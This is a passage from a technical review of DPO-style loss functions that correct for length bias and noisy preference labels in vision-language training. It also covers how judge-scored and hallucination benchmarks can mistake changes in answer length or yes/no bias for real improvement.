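where $\rho_t(y)$ is the log-probability of token $t$ in the trained model minus its log-probability in the reference model, and $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions. If training changes the log-probability of every token by the same amount, the two sums cancel, whichever answer is longer. The disadvantage is that the sample can miss the decisive word. With 8 positions drawn from the 18-word answer about the planes, the wrong number "seven" enters the margin in only 44% of steps.

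Per-token averaging uses every token but divides each sum by the length of the answer:

$$m_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\beta}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\rho_t(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\rho_t(y_l)$$

A uniform change cancels here too, but each token in a short answer now counts for more. In the planes pair, each token in the correct answer has a weight of 1/8 and the word "seven" has a weight of 1/18, so the loss raises each correct token more than twice as strongly as it lowers the mistake. Averaging also makes margins much smaller, which changes the meaning of $\beta$. Lu and colleagues tried multiplying the average by the mean length of the two answers to restore the scale. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) reports that random sampling worked slightly better.

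Equal token counts in the loss don't guarantee that a model's answers stay the same length. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained Llama 3 8B on 52,582 text-only pairs about a set of stories. The rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of the pairs. After training with SamPO, the model's average answer to a multiple-choice question shrank from 28 words to 2, just the word "Answer" and a letter. Accuracy rose slightly, from 56.2% to 57.3%. SamPO removed the direct effect of token count, but the model still moved towards the short style of the chosen answers.

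### Assuming that a fixed share of labels is wrong

Length corrections leave the labels as they are. Another group of losses assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and that the errors are random. The smoothed DPO loss, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as only probably right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

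This has the same form as the expected loss under random label flips, so the best margin is finite even for a pair that always carries the same label. Smoothing makes the model less confident but does not undo the errors. The unbiased loss, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

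If errors really strike at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss over noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct ones. More generally, suppose that a share $c$ of the labels in some group of pairs is right. Training with the unbiased loss then has the same average effect as ordinary DPO with a share

$$c'=\frac{c-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

of right labels. When the errors are random, $c=1-\varepsilon$ and $c'=1$, as intended.

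#### Why a constant rate fails on systematic noise

A judge that favours long answers might label every pair correctly when the better answer is longer, but only 45% of pairs correctly when it is shorter. If each kind makes up half the dataset, 27.5% of all labels are wrong. A developer who checks a random sample would find roughly this rate and might set $\varepsilon=0.275$. The table shows the share of correct labels that each loss in effect learns from.

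| Better answer | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed loss | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 100% | 73% | 161% |
| Shorter | 45% | 48% | 39% |

In the second group, the unbiased correction lowers the share from 45% to 39%, so the model learns to prefer the worse answer more strongly than it would with ordinary DPO. In the first group, the correction gives a share of 161%, which is impossible as a probability and lets the loss keep falling without limit as the margins grow. Smoothing brings the second group's share closer to 50% but can't raise it above 50%.

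A separate rate for each group would work better. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, the formula gives 100% for both, because a rate above one half effectively reverses the labels. To find those rates, the developer would need trusted labels for a sample of pairs, divided by which answer is longer. The correction would also be noisy, because at a rate of 0.55 the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ is −10, which magnifies chance differences between the pairs.

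#### UDPO

Another problem with the unbiased loss is that developers rarely know the error rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that tolerates overestimates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the assumed error rate. With $a=0$, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With a positive $a$, the loss on a single pair can't exceed $-\log a$, so a pair that the model strongly disagrees with stops pulling on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that the loss still leads to the right preferences if the true error rate is lower than the assumed one. They conclude that a developer can safely set $a$ high.

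To test the loss, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B on conversations and on summaries after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-5 compared the trained models' answers with answers from the same models before preference training. Averaged over both datasets and all flip rates, the Llama model won 71.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, 70.7% with the smoothed loss, 84.7% with the unbiased loss and 85.9% with UDPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting for random errors, which the older unbiased loss already did, and UDPO added little to it when the researchers tuned both. On UltraFeedback, with no added flips, UDPO raised the win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.3% to 60.6% for Qwen3 8B.

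The proof requires every pair's label to be more likely right than wrong. A judge that is right on only 45% of some group violates this condition, and a high $\hat\varepsilon$ then does harm. In the example above, UDPO with $\hat\varepsilon=0.275$ also gives 39% in the second group, and raising $\hat\varepsilon$ to 0.4 lowers this figure to 25%.

### Estimating the noise during training

#### NaPO

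Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) change both the data and the loss in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*. They began with RLAIF-V's pairs and had LLaVA-1.5 7B write two more rejected answers to each question. It wrote one without the image, so it had to rely on the question and patterns learned in training, and the other without the question, so it could only describe the image.

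These answers are not always bad. A model that can't see a photograph of a bear may guess that the bear is brown and be right. The pair then teaches the model to reject a correct answer. To limit the damage, Zhang, Tang and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}}=\frac{1-\sigma(m)^q}{q}$$

for the pairs with added answers and keep ordinary DPO for the original ones. As $q$ approaches 0, NaPO becomes the DPO loss, which is a form of cross-entropy. At $q=1$ it is $1-\sigma(m)$, the absolute error, which learns more slowly but limits the influence of wrong labels. The training sets $q$ by the formula

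$$q=1-\sigma(k\,\bar m)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average margin in the current batch and $k$ is a constant. The idea came from 100 samples that the researchers labelled by hand, in which the mistaken pairs tended to have smaller margins. For answers written without the image, this pattern appeared in the per-token margin, and for answers written without the question, in the summed margin, so the two types use different versions of $\bar m$.

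All pairs of one type in a batch share the same $q$, so the estimate is less specific than the name "noise-aware" suggests. It may also hardly change, because $k$ is only 0.01 for summed margins. $q$ starts at 0.5 and would still be 0.475 at an average margin of 10. NaPO therefore behaves much like a fixed mixture of the two losses, unless the researchers calculated the margin on a larger scale than the printed formula implies.

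The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The first two scores, where higher is better, come from VLind-Bench, which tests how much a model relies on its expectations instead of the picture. The last column is the share of Object HalBench descriptions that include an invented object.

| Training pairs | Loss | Language-prior score | Commonsense-bias score | Descriptions with an invented object |
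|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6% |
| RLAIF-V | DPO | 25.4 | 39.4 | 32.0% |
| RLAIF-V and added answers | DPO | 32.2 | 43.4 | 29.0% |
| RLAIF-V and added answers | NaPO, without margin weights | 38.2 | 50.0 | 27.7% |
| RLAIF-V and added answers | NaPO, with margin weights | 44.0 | 58.9 | 25.7% |

The margin weights in the last row give more influence to whichever type of pair has the larger margins. The added answers alone raised the language-prior score by 6.8 points. Changing the loss added another 6.0 points without the weights and 11.8 with them. Both changes therefore helped, and neither made the other unnecessary. The model's coverage of the objects in AMBER's images also rose, from 52.0% with DPO on RLAIF-V to 54.1%, so it did not achieve these gains by mentioning less.

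The advantage was smaller for LLaVA-1.5 13B, where 23.7% of descriptions contained an invented object with the full method, compared with 25.8% with DPO on RLAIF-V. NaPO also scored lower than DPO on the commonsense-bias measure, 40.4 against 44.7, when the 7-billion-parameter model trained without the answers written from the image alone.

NaPO does not correct for length. A model that sees a picture but no question may well write a general description, which would often be longer than the chosen answer. The added pairs could then teach the model to prefer short answers as well as relevant ones.

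#### PLC-DPO

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, estimate separately for each pair whether its label is right, reversed or uninformative. Their method first compares the pair's margin with a running average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of recent margins, giving $z=(m-\mu)/s$. It then turns $z$ into three weights that add up to one. A high $z$ favours "clean", a low $z$ favours "flip", and a $z$ near zero increases the weight of "tie". Each weight multiplies a different loss:

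$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flip}}=-\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}=\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first is ordinary DPO, the second reverses the label, and the third pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with DPO alone, then mixes in the corrected loss, more strongly for pairs where one weight dominates.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on 57 combinations of text-only dataset, model and benchmark, with a reward model as judge. On average, it won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5% for the next best method, although its worst result was 41.2%. Of the three actions, reversal mattered most. In one set of tests, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the "flip" loss, but only to 57.6% without the "tie" loss. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the "flip" weight ranked a flipped pair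 above an unflipped one about 73% of the time, which is well above chance. However, many correct labels must also have received a high "flip" weight.

The method can favour reversing a label even when it matches the model's own ranking. If a pair's margin is 0.5 while recent margins average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, $z$ is −2. The method then treats the label as suspect only because recent pairs had larger margins.

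#### When the exceptions look like mistakes

UDPO, NaPO and PLC-DPO treat strong disagreement between the model and a label as a sign that the label is wrong. The table shows the weight of a pair's gradient at several margins, with $q=0.5$ for NaPO and an assumed error rate of 20% for UDPO.

| Margin | DPO | NaPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
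| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Reducing the influence of low-margin pairs, or reversing them, makes sense when label errors are random, because a model that has learned the general pattern will rank the rejected answer higher in many of the mislabeled pairs. But if the general pattern is a shortcut, the model will do the same in correctly labeled pairs that contradict the shortcut. Suppose the shorter answer is chosen in 76% of pairs, as in POVID, and the model has learned to prefer short answers. The remaining 24% then have low or negative margins. NaPO and UDPO would reduce their influence, and PLC-DPO might reverse them, although the model could learn from these pairs that shorter is not always better.

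Li, Wen and colleagues weight reward model training in the opposite way, giving more weight to pairs that a text-only model gets wrong. A developer using a noise-robust loss on biased pairs can check for the problem by comparing the average weight of pairs whose chosen answer is longer with that of pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. If one group loses most of its weight early in training, and a sample of its labels is correct, the loss is preserving the model's reliance on answer length.

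### Showing the model what the bias looks like

Methods can't distinguish a wrong label from an exception to a shortcut by the margin alone, so some use extra information. CNRPO, the method in *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025), needs a small additional dataset that gives the model examples of each known bias, such as pairs in which the longer answer often wins because of its length.

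In the first stage, the model trains on these pairs with a special trigger added to each question. It learns to behave in the biased way when the trigger is present. The second stage uses the main dataset and the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\,h_\theta(x)-\beta\,h_{\text{ref}}(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,h_\theta(x+t_i)\Big)$$

where $h(x)=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, $t_i$ is the trigger for bias $i$, and $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\lambda_i$ are weights. The gradient ignores the last sum. If the model with the trigger already prefers the chosen answer, the sum is positive and the pair has less influence, because the bias could explain its label. If the biased model prefers the rejected answer, the pair has more influence. This works like the length term of Park and colleagues, except that the model learns the correction from examples. A developer working with image data could therefore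 supply examples in which the shorter answer wins.

Afzali and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback after adding pairs whose chosen answers were much longer than the rejected ones. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those the model gave before preference training, on 150 prompts.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased pairs | Average length in tokens | Win rate, 50% biased pairs | Average length in tokens |
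|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| Unbiased loss | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

The unbiased loss had the highest win rate but also the longest answers, which GPT-4 may have favoured. Length can't fully explain its lead, since CNRPO won more often than DPO with shorter answers. Comparing answers of similar length would show more clearly which method learned better content.

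### Cancelling the style signal

Yamamoto and Kawahara propose Style-Debiased DPO, which deals with length, wording and format together. It suits data in which a trusted answer is always chosen over the model's own answer. When the model has already learned much of the material, many of its rejected answers are factually correct and differ from the trusted ones only in style, but ordinary DPO still makes them less likely.

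A judge model first determines whether each rejected answer agrees with the facts. If the answer is wrong, the pair keeps its label. If it is right, the method reverses the label and multiplies the loss by a weight $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(m) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong}\\[2pt] -w\log\sigma(-m) & \text{if the rejected answer is right}\end{cases}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

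where $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. Suppose that 100 of 300 rejected answers are wrong, so $p=1/3$ and $w=1/2$. At the start of training, every margin is zero, and if the style difference is the same in every pair, each pushes the model's style equally hard. The 100 ordinary pairs then push towards the style of the trusted answers with a total strength of 100. The 200 reversed pairs push the other way with a strength of $200\times\frac12=100$. The two cancel, and only the differences in fact remain.

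On multiple-choice questions about the stories, Style-Debiased DPO raised Llama 3 8B's score from 56.2% to 59.2% after training on half of the pairs, but the score fell to 58.0% by the end. Ordinary DPO with the same learning rate reached 56.0% at best. Style-Debiased DPO's best result varied between 56.6% and 59.9% over three random seeds, so its lead over SamPO's 57.3% is uncertain. Its advantage over ordinary DPO was much clearer on questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.5% on these questions before preference training, 73.8% after DPO and 98.2% after Style-Debiased DPO.

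The drawback was much longer answers. On the story questions, the average length rose from 28 words to 200 at the best point and 382 at the end, when 14% of answers exceeded 1,000 words. Many of these long answers gave the chosen option near the beginning and then repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit. On the questions about changing facts, 18% of answers exceeded 1,000 words. Yamamoto and Kawahara had already left the end-of-answer marker out of the loss because most outputs in early runs reached the limit.

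This verbosity shows how limited the cancellation is. It applies to the average gradient at the start of training and may not hold once the margins change. About two thirds of the story pairs had reversed labels, which made the longer answers more likely. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest adding a length correction but have not tested the combination.

The method also needs pairs in which both answers are right. POVID has few or none, because its rejected answers are supposed to contain errors. A developer could add some, for example by pairing "There are four planes visible in the image" with "Four planes can be seen in the image". Tie training, which Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute to Moya and colleagues, adds such pairs and labels them at random. By their analysis, random labels weaken the style signal without cancelling it, but don't require the style difference to be the same in every pair.

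### Damping answers that are already unlikely

CW-DPO adjusts how strongly DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue that DPO pushes too hard on rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write. Lowering their probability further teaches the model little, and the probability taken from them tends to go to whichever answer is already most likely.

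CW-DPO multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a "cooling" weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-w_c\,\Delta_l)\big),\qquad w_c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l)-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers before multiplication by $\beta$, and $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token. The constant $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets where damping begins, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it increases. If $\ell_{\text{floor}}=-3$ and $\tau=0.5$, a rejected answer averaging −2 has a weight of 0.88, and one averaging −4 has a weight of 0.12.

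In a preparatory stage, Zhang, Cai and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning on both good answers and slightly wrong ones, which they say stops the model from dismissing the wrong answers too early. Their formula does the opposite, because it penalizes the model when the wrong answers are too likely. Either the formula or the explanation must contain an error, so the stage is hard to reproduce from the paper.

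The tests used Qwen2.5-VL. The paper reports a CIDEr score 3.4 points higher than that of PPO, an online reinforcement learning method. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human-written ones. The paper also reports a gain of 2.4 percentage points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and convergence in half as many training steps. For comparison, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the model's MMMU accuracy from 70.2% to 71.8%.

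CW-DPO may reduce the damage from rejected answers in an unfamiliar style, because such answers often have a low probability. But it doesn't remove the length cue. If training changes every token's log-probability by $\delta$, the margin becomes $\beta\delta(T_w-w_cT_l)$. For the 8-word and 18-word answers about the planes, the margin is zero only when $w_c=0.44$. Above that value, the model can still enlarge the margin by making all text less likely, and below it, the model can do so by making all text more likely. A fluent wrong answer in the model's own style keeps nearly its full weight, whether the model rejects it for its content or its length.

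### Changing the loss or the data

A loss can only use differences that the data contains. If the chosen answer is shorter in every pair, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether accuracy or brevity made it better. A length correction can reduce the influence of brevity, but only because the developer decided length should not matter. The developer may not know to correct for other cues, such as a recurring phrase or a type of implausible error. In POVID, where a text-only reward model picks the chosen answer 99.5% of the time, correcting for length would leave many other cues in place.

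Removing doubtful pairs is not always enough either. Yamamoto and Kawahara filtered out pairs whose rejected answers were factually correct and trained on the rest with ordinary DPO. Across three learning rates and two versions of the judge's score, the best accuracy was 56.8%, barely above the starting point of 56.2%. The remaining labels were more reliable, but the chosen and rejected answers still differed in style. Reversing the doubtful pairs worked better, but it also kept far more training data, since the filters removed 66% to 88% of the pairs.

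The table compares what each method requires and what can go wrong when the pairs have a length bias.

| Method | Tested on | What the developer must provide | Main risk with length-biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length term | Text | The sign and size of $\alpha$ | The wrong sign strengthens the bias |
| SamPO | Text | Nothing further | Style cues remain, and answers may still shrink |
| Unbiased loss | Text | The error rate | A single rate can make the bias worse |
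| UDPO | Text | An upper limit for the error rate | It fails where most labels are wrong |
| NaPO | Images | Rejected answers written with hidden inputs | Pairs that contradict the shortcut lose weight |
| PLC-DPO | Text | Settings for the three weights | Correct labels that contradict the shortcut may be reversed |
| CNRPO | Text | Examples of each bias | Biases without examples remain |
| Style-Debiased DPO | Text | A judge of factual agreement | Very long, repetitive answers |
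| CW-DPO | Images | A preparatory training stage and two constants | The length cue remains |

Better data makes some of these corrections unnecessary. VaPR's chosen and rejected answers differ in length by only 3 tokens on average, so a length term with $\alpha=0.05$ would usually change the margin by about 0.15. The two answers also read much alike, so CW-DPO would probably damp few of the rejected ones. Developers who can repair the pairs should do so first and audit them again. For any length bias that remains, SamPO is a cautious choice because it doesn't require choosing a sign for the correction. Noise-robust losses are better suited to random labelling errors, which rewording the answers does not fix.

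## Testing whether the trained model has improved

A model can score higher after preference training because it reads images better, or because its answers now have a length or style that the benchmark rewards. These biases can therefore mislead a developer in the final test as well as in the training data.

### VaPR on ten benchmarks

Wadhawan and colleagues tested six models before and after DPO on VaPR's 30,000 pairs. GPT-4 scored the answers on three of the ten benchmarks: LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and ConTextual, whose questions are about images that contain text. The other seven have fixed correct answers. SEED-Bench and MMStar cover general perception and reasoning, CV-Bench covers counting and spatial relations, MathVista covers mathematics, and MMMU covers university subjects. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in the picture. NaturalBench pairs two questions with two similar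 images, so each question has a different answer for each image.

The paper gives average gains of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 22 points counts as 10%. The table lists these gains for each model, recalculated from the published scores, with and without the three benchmarks that GPT-4 scored.

| Model | Mean gain, all ten | Mean gain, seven without GPT-4 scoring | Scores that fell (points) |
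|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.2% | 3.6% | POPE (−0.5) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 6.3% | 5.2% | MMMU (−0.3) |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 4.7% | 2.0% | MathVista (−0.1) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 2.9% | 1.2% | MMMU (−0.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.6% | 1.2% | LLaVA-Bench (−1.0), MMMU (−0.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.9% | 1.0% | MMMU (−0.3) |

Relative gains give great weight to benchmarks on which a model starts with a low score. LLaVA-1.5 7B gained 3.8 points on ConTextual, which is a 23% increase because it started at 16.8. Its average gain was 2.3 points over all ten benchmarks and 0.8 points over the seven with fixed answers. For the 13B model, NaturalBench accounts for much of the 5.2% average relative gain on those seven, and the average over the other six is 2.4%.

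Of the 60 scores, 52 rose, 7 fell and 1 stayed the same. Half of the 60 were statistically significant improvements in a test that repeatedly drew random halves of each benchmark. All six models improved significantly on CV-Bench and NaturalBench. Neither benchmark uses a judge, so these results are the best evidence that VaPR taught the models more than a new writing style. The significance test accounts for chance in the selection of questions but not for differences between training runs.

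The drops in MMMU scores are small but probably not due to chance. Wadhawan and colleagues also trained on 3,000 and 10,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL 3B's score fell with every increase in data, from 45.7 to 45.3, 45.1 and 44.9. Qwen2-VL 7B's score fell steadily in the same way. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that the models may trade some knowledge for better perception.

#### The supervised fine-tuning control

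As a control, the researchers fine-tuned each model on VaPR's chosen answers alone, which lowered every score. LLaVA-1.5 7B fell only from 64.8 to 64.0 on LLaVA-Bench, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 101.4 to 80.2 there and from 80.1 to 69.4 on CV-Bench. Good answers to well-chosen questions were therefore not enough to improve the models, which also needed the rejected answers.

Comparing DPO with fine-tuning doesn't show which property of the rejected answers mattered. DPO on the same questions with longer or reworded rejected answers might have worked just as well. The newer Qwen models may also have performed worse because fine-tuning made them imitate answers from an older, weaker model's training data. DPO would have limited this imitation through its reference model.

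### How a judge turns style into a gain

Judges tend to favour informative answers, even wrong ones. Suppose that two models are equally accurate and that informativeness has no connection with which answer is better. By the rates that Zou and colleagues measured, GPT-4o would pick the more informative answer in about 80% of comparisons. If preference training made a model's answer the more informative one in 70% of comparisons, the trained model would win

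$$0.7\times0.795+0.3\times0.205\approx62\%$$

of them without being any more accurate. The three benchmarks in VaPR's evaluation score answers in other ways, so the effect there could be smaller or larger.

The ConTextual result most needs such a check. Four of the six models made their largest relative gain on this benchmark, although Wadhawan and colleagues had removed questions about reading text from the training data. They attribute the gain to better perception and spatial reasoning, which is possible, but the trained models may also have learned to answer more fully. The paper does not report how long the models' answers were before and after training.

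Developers of text-only benchmarks correct for length when they combine a judge's verdicts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the correction built into the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2, which leaves the answers and verdicts as they are and adds a length feature to the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, such a model reads

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(q_A-q_B+\gamma\,d_{AB})$$

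where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two models, $d_{AB}$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, which the developer estimates from the verdicts. A developer could apply this to answers about images without changing anything. The estimate requires comparisons in which each model sometimes writes the longer answer. If the trained model's answers are always longer by the same amount, the formula cannot separate length from quality.

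The correction can also remove too much, since some long answers are better because they contain more. LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, added length and Markdown to its ranking model in 2024. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), this changed the ranking but could not show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. The same paper analyses about 137,000 votes from a French arena and compares the adjusted rankings with independent leaderboards. This comparison is more informative than assuming that the adjusted ranking is correct.

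### Hallucinating less by mentioning less

Judge-scored benchmarks can reward longer answers, whereas hallucination counts tend to reward shorter ones. The usual measure for captions is CHAIR. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives its two versions as

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all mentioned objects}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

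*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) points out that longer captions are more likely to contain at least one error and so score worse on the second version. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 23% of captions with five objects and 40% of captions with ten contain an error. The first version avoids this problem, but its score still improves if a model leaves out the objects it identifies with the least confidence.

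*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that change how a finished model generates text, using three models. The methods that lowered hallucination also lowered object recall, visual coverage or detail. A method from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The method still produced shorter captions when the test was repeated with a fixed maximum length.

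#### Comparing models at equal recall

For preference training, *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) provides the most thorough analysis, testing published versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B on detailed descriptions of 500 images. In the table, recall is the share of the objects in the images that the captions mention. The CHAIR-DPO method builds its preference pairs with the CHAIR score itself.

| Model | Mentioned objects that are wrong (CHAIR$_i$) | Recall | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption |
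|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 |

RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's but name a third fewer kinds of object, which a comparison of word counts would not show. RLAIF-V's training data may be part of the reason. Counting wrong claims favors answers that contain fewer claims, and the length filter then balances the number of words but not the number of objects.

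To find out how much of the improvement came with this loss of recall, Lee made the original model stop earlier. Adding a constant to the score of the end-of-answer token shortens every caption, and Lee raised the constant until the original model's recall matched that of the trained one. The share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces is

$$s=\frac{H_{\text{base}}-H_{\text{stop}}}{H_{\text{base}}-H_{\text{trained}}}$$

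where $H$ is CHAIR$_i$ for the original model, the same model stopped early, and the trained model. For RLAIF-V, stopping early lowered the rate from 14.4% to about 7.7%, so $s$ is 61%. It was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR, and on another 500 images the three shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage at equal recall.

RLAIF-V therefore keeps a real advantage of 4 to 5 percentage points. The shares do not mean that the trained models improved by stopping early, since their captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the original model's shortened captions. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall because they mostly repeated objects they had already named. Matching the original model's captions to the trained models' captions by length instead of recall reproduced at most 24% of the improvement, so controlling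 only for length would have made the training look much more successful.

A model can hallucinate less without recalling fewer of the objects in an image. On AMBER, Yu, Xu and colleagues list GPT-4V with a CHAIR score of 4.6 and coverage of 67.1% of the objects, while LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 7.7 with coverage of 51.6%. OPA-DPO, another preference method for LLaVA, reached 2.6, but its coverage fell to 45.5%.

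#### POVID's longer captions

In Lee's test, the model trained on POVID wrote 97 words per caption instead of 90, although POVID's rejected answers are usually longer than its chosen ones and might be expected to make the model write less. Recall rose slightly to 81.4%. CHAIR$_i$ improved from 14.4% to 13.7%, but the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object rose from 47.2% to 58.0%, so a developer could report either an improvement or a setback by choosing one of these two measures.

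Results for POVID also differ between papers. Its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 7.7 to 5.0 in the table by Yu, Xu and colleagues but rose from 7.5 to 9.8 in Lee's test. Different versions of the trained model or different generation settings could explain this, so a paper should state both.

#### Replacing the image

Lee also tested whether the trained models had learned to use the image. Each model assigned a probability to every object word in the original model's captions. A model that has learned to check the image should lower the probability of false objects more than that of real ones, and this difference should mostly disappear when another image replaces the right one.

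RLAIF-V passed the test, because the difference in log-probability was 4.21 with the right image and only 0.85 with a wrong one. For CHAIR-DPO it was 0.52 in both cases. For CSR it was 0.32 with the right image and 0.51 with a wrong one, and for POVID it was 0.42 and 1.04, respectively. These three models had learned something about which objects tend to be false in LLaVA's captions, but the test showed no sign that they relied more on the image to recognise those objects.

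### Fewer "Yes" answers

Before preference training, the models that Wadhawan and colleagues tested on NaturalBench answered "Yes" too often. After training on VaPR, they answered "Yes" less often and began to favour "No", most clearly LLaVA-1.5 13B. The paper attributes the change to better perception and reasoning.

Each NaturalBench question has a different answer for each of its two images, so "Yes" and "No" should be correct equally often. A model that answers "No" more than half the time must therefore give more wrong "No" answers than wrong "Yes" answers. If training raises the share of "No" answers from below half to above half, that suggests a new bias, although training may also have made the model better at interpreting images.

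Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of questions with the correct answer "Yes" to which the model says "Yes", and let $F$ be the false alarm rate, the share with the correct answer "No" to which it also says "Yes". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the standard formulas

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart. The criterion $c$ is negative if it leans towards "Yes" and positive if it leans towards "No".

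The table shows three imaginary models with the same sensitivity, $d'=1$. The last column gives the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both images, assuming its errors on the two images are independent.

| Criterion $c$ | Says "Yes" | Accuracy | Right for both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 73% | 65% | 37% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 48% |
| +0.7 | 27% | 65% | 37% |

A model that loses its bias toward answering "Yes" can thus gain 11 percentage points on paired questions without getting any better at interpreting images. Some of VaPR's improvement on NaturalBench may have come from this, which weakens one of its two most consistent results. CV-Bench, which covers counting, spatial relations and distance, is less vulnerable to this problem.

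Real models with the same sensitivity can differ just as much in bias. In a test of video models, *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports a $d'$ of 0.51 for both Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a criterion of +0.08 for the first and −0.70 for the second. A model with high sensitivity can still be biased. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 called 86.9% of portraits AI-generated, including most of the real photographs.

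Lee's analysis of POPE gives more reason for caution. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Yes" to 41–44% of POPE's questions, while RLAIF-V did so for only 34–35% and was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate. Lee then shifted the original model's preference between "Yes" and "No" by a constant until it answered "Yes" as often as each trained model. The shifted model matched the accuracy of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO to within 0.8 points, so preference training had changed little on these questions except how readily the models answered "Yes".

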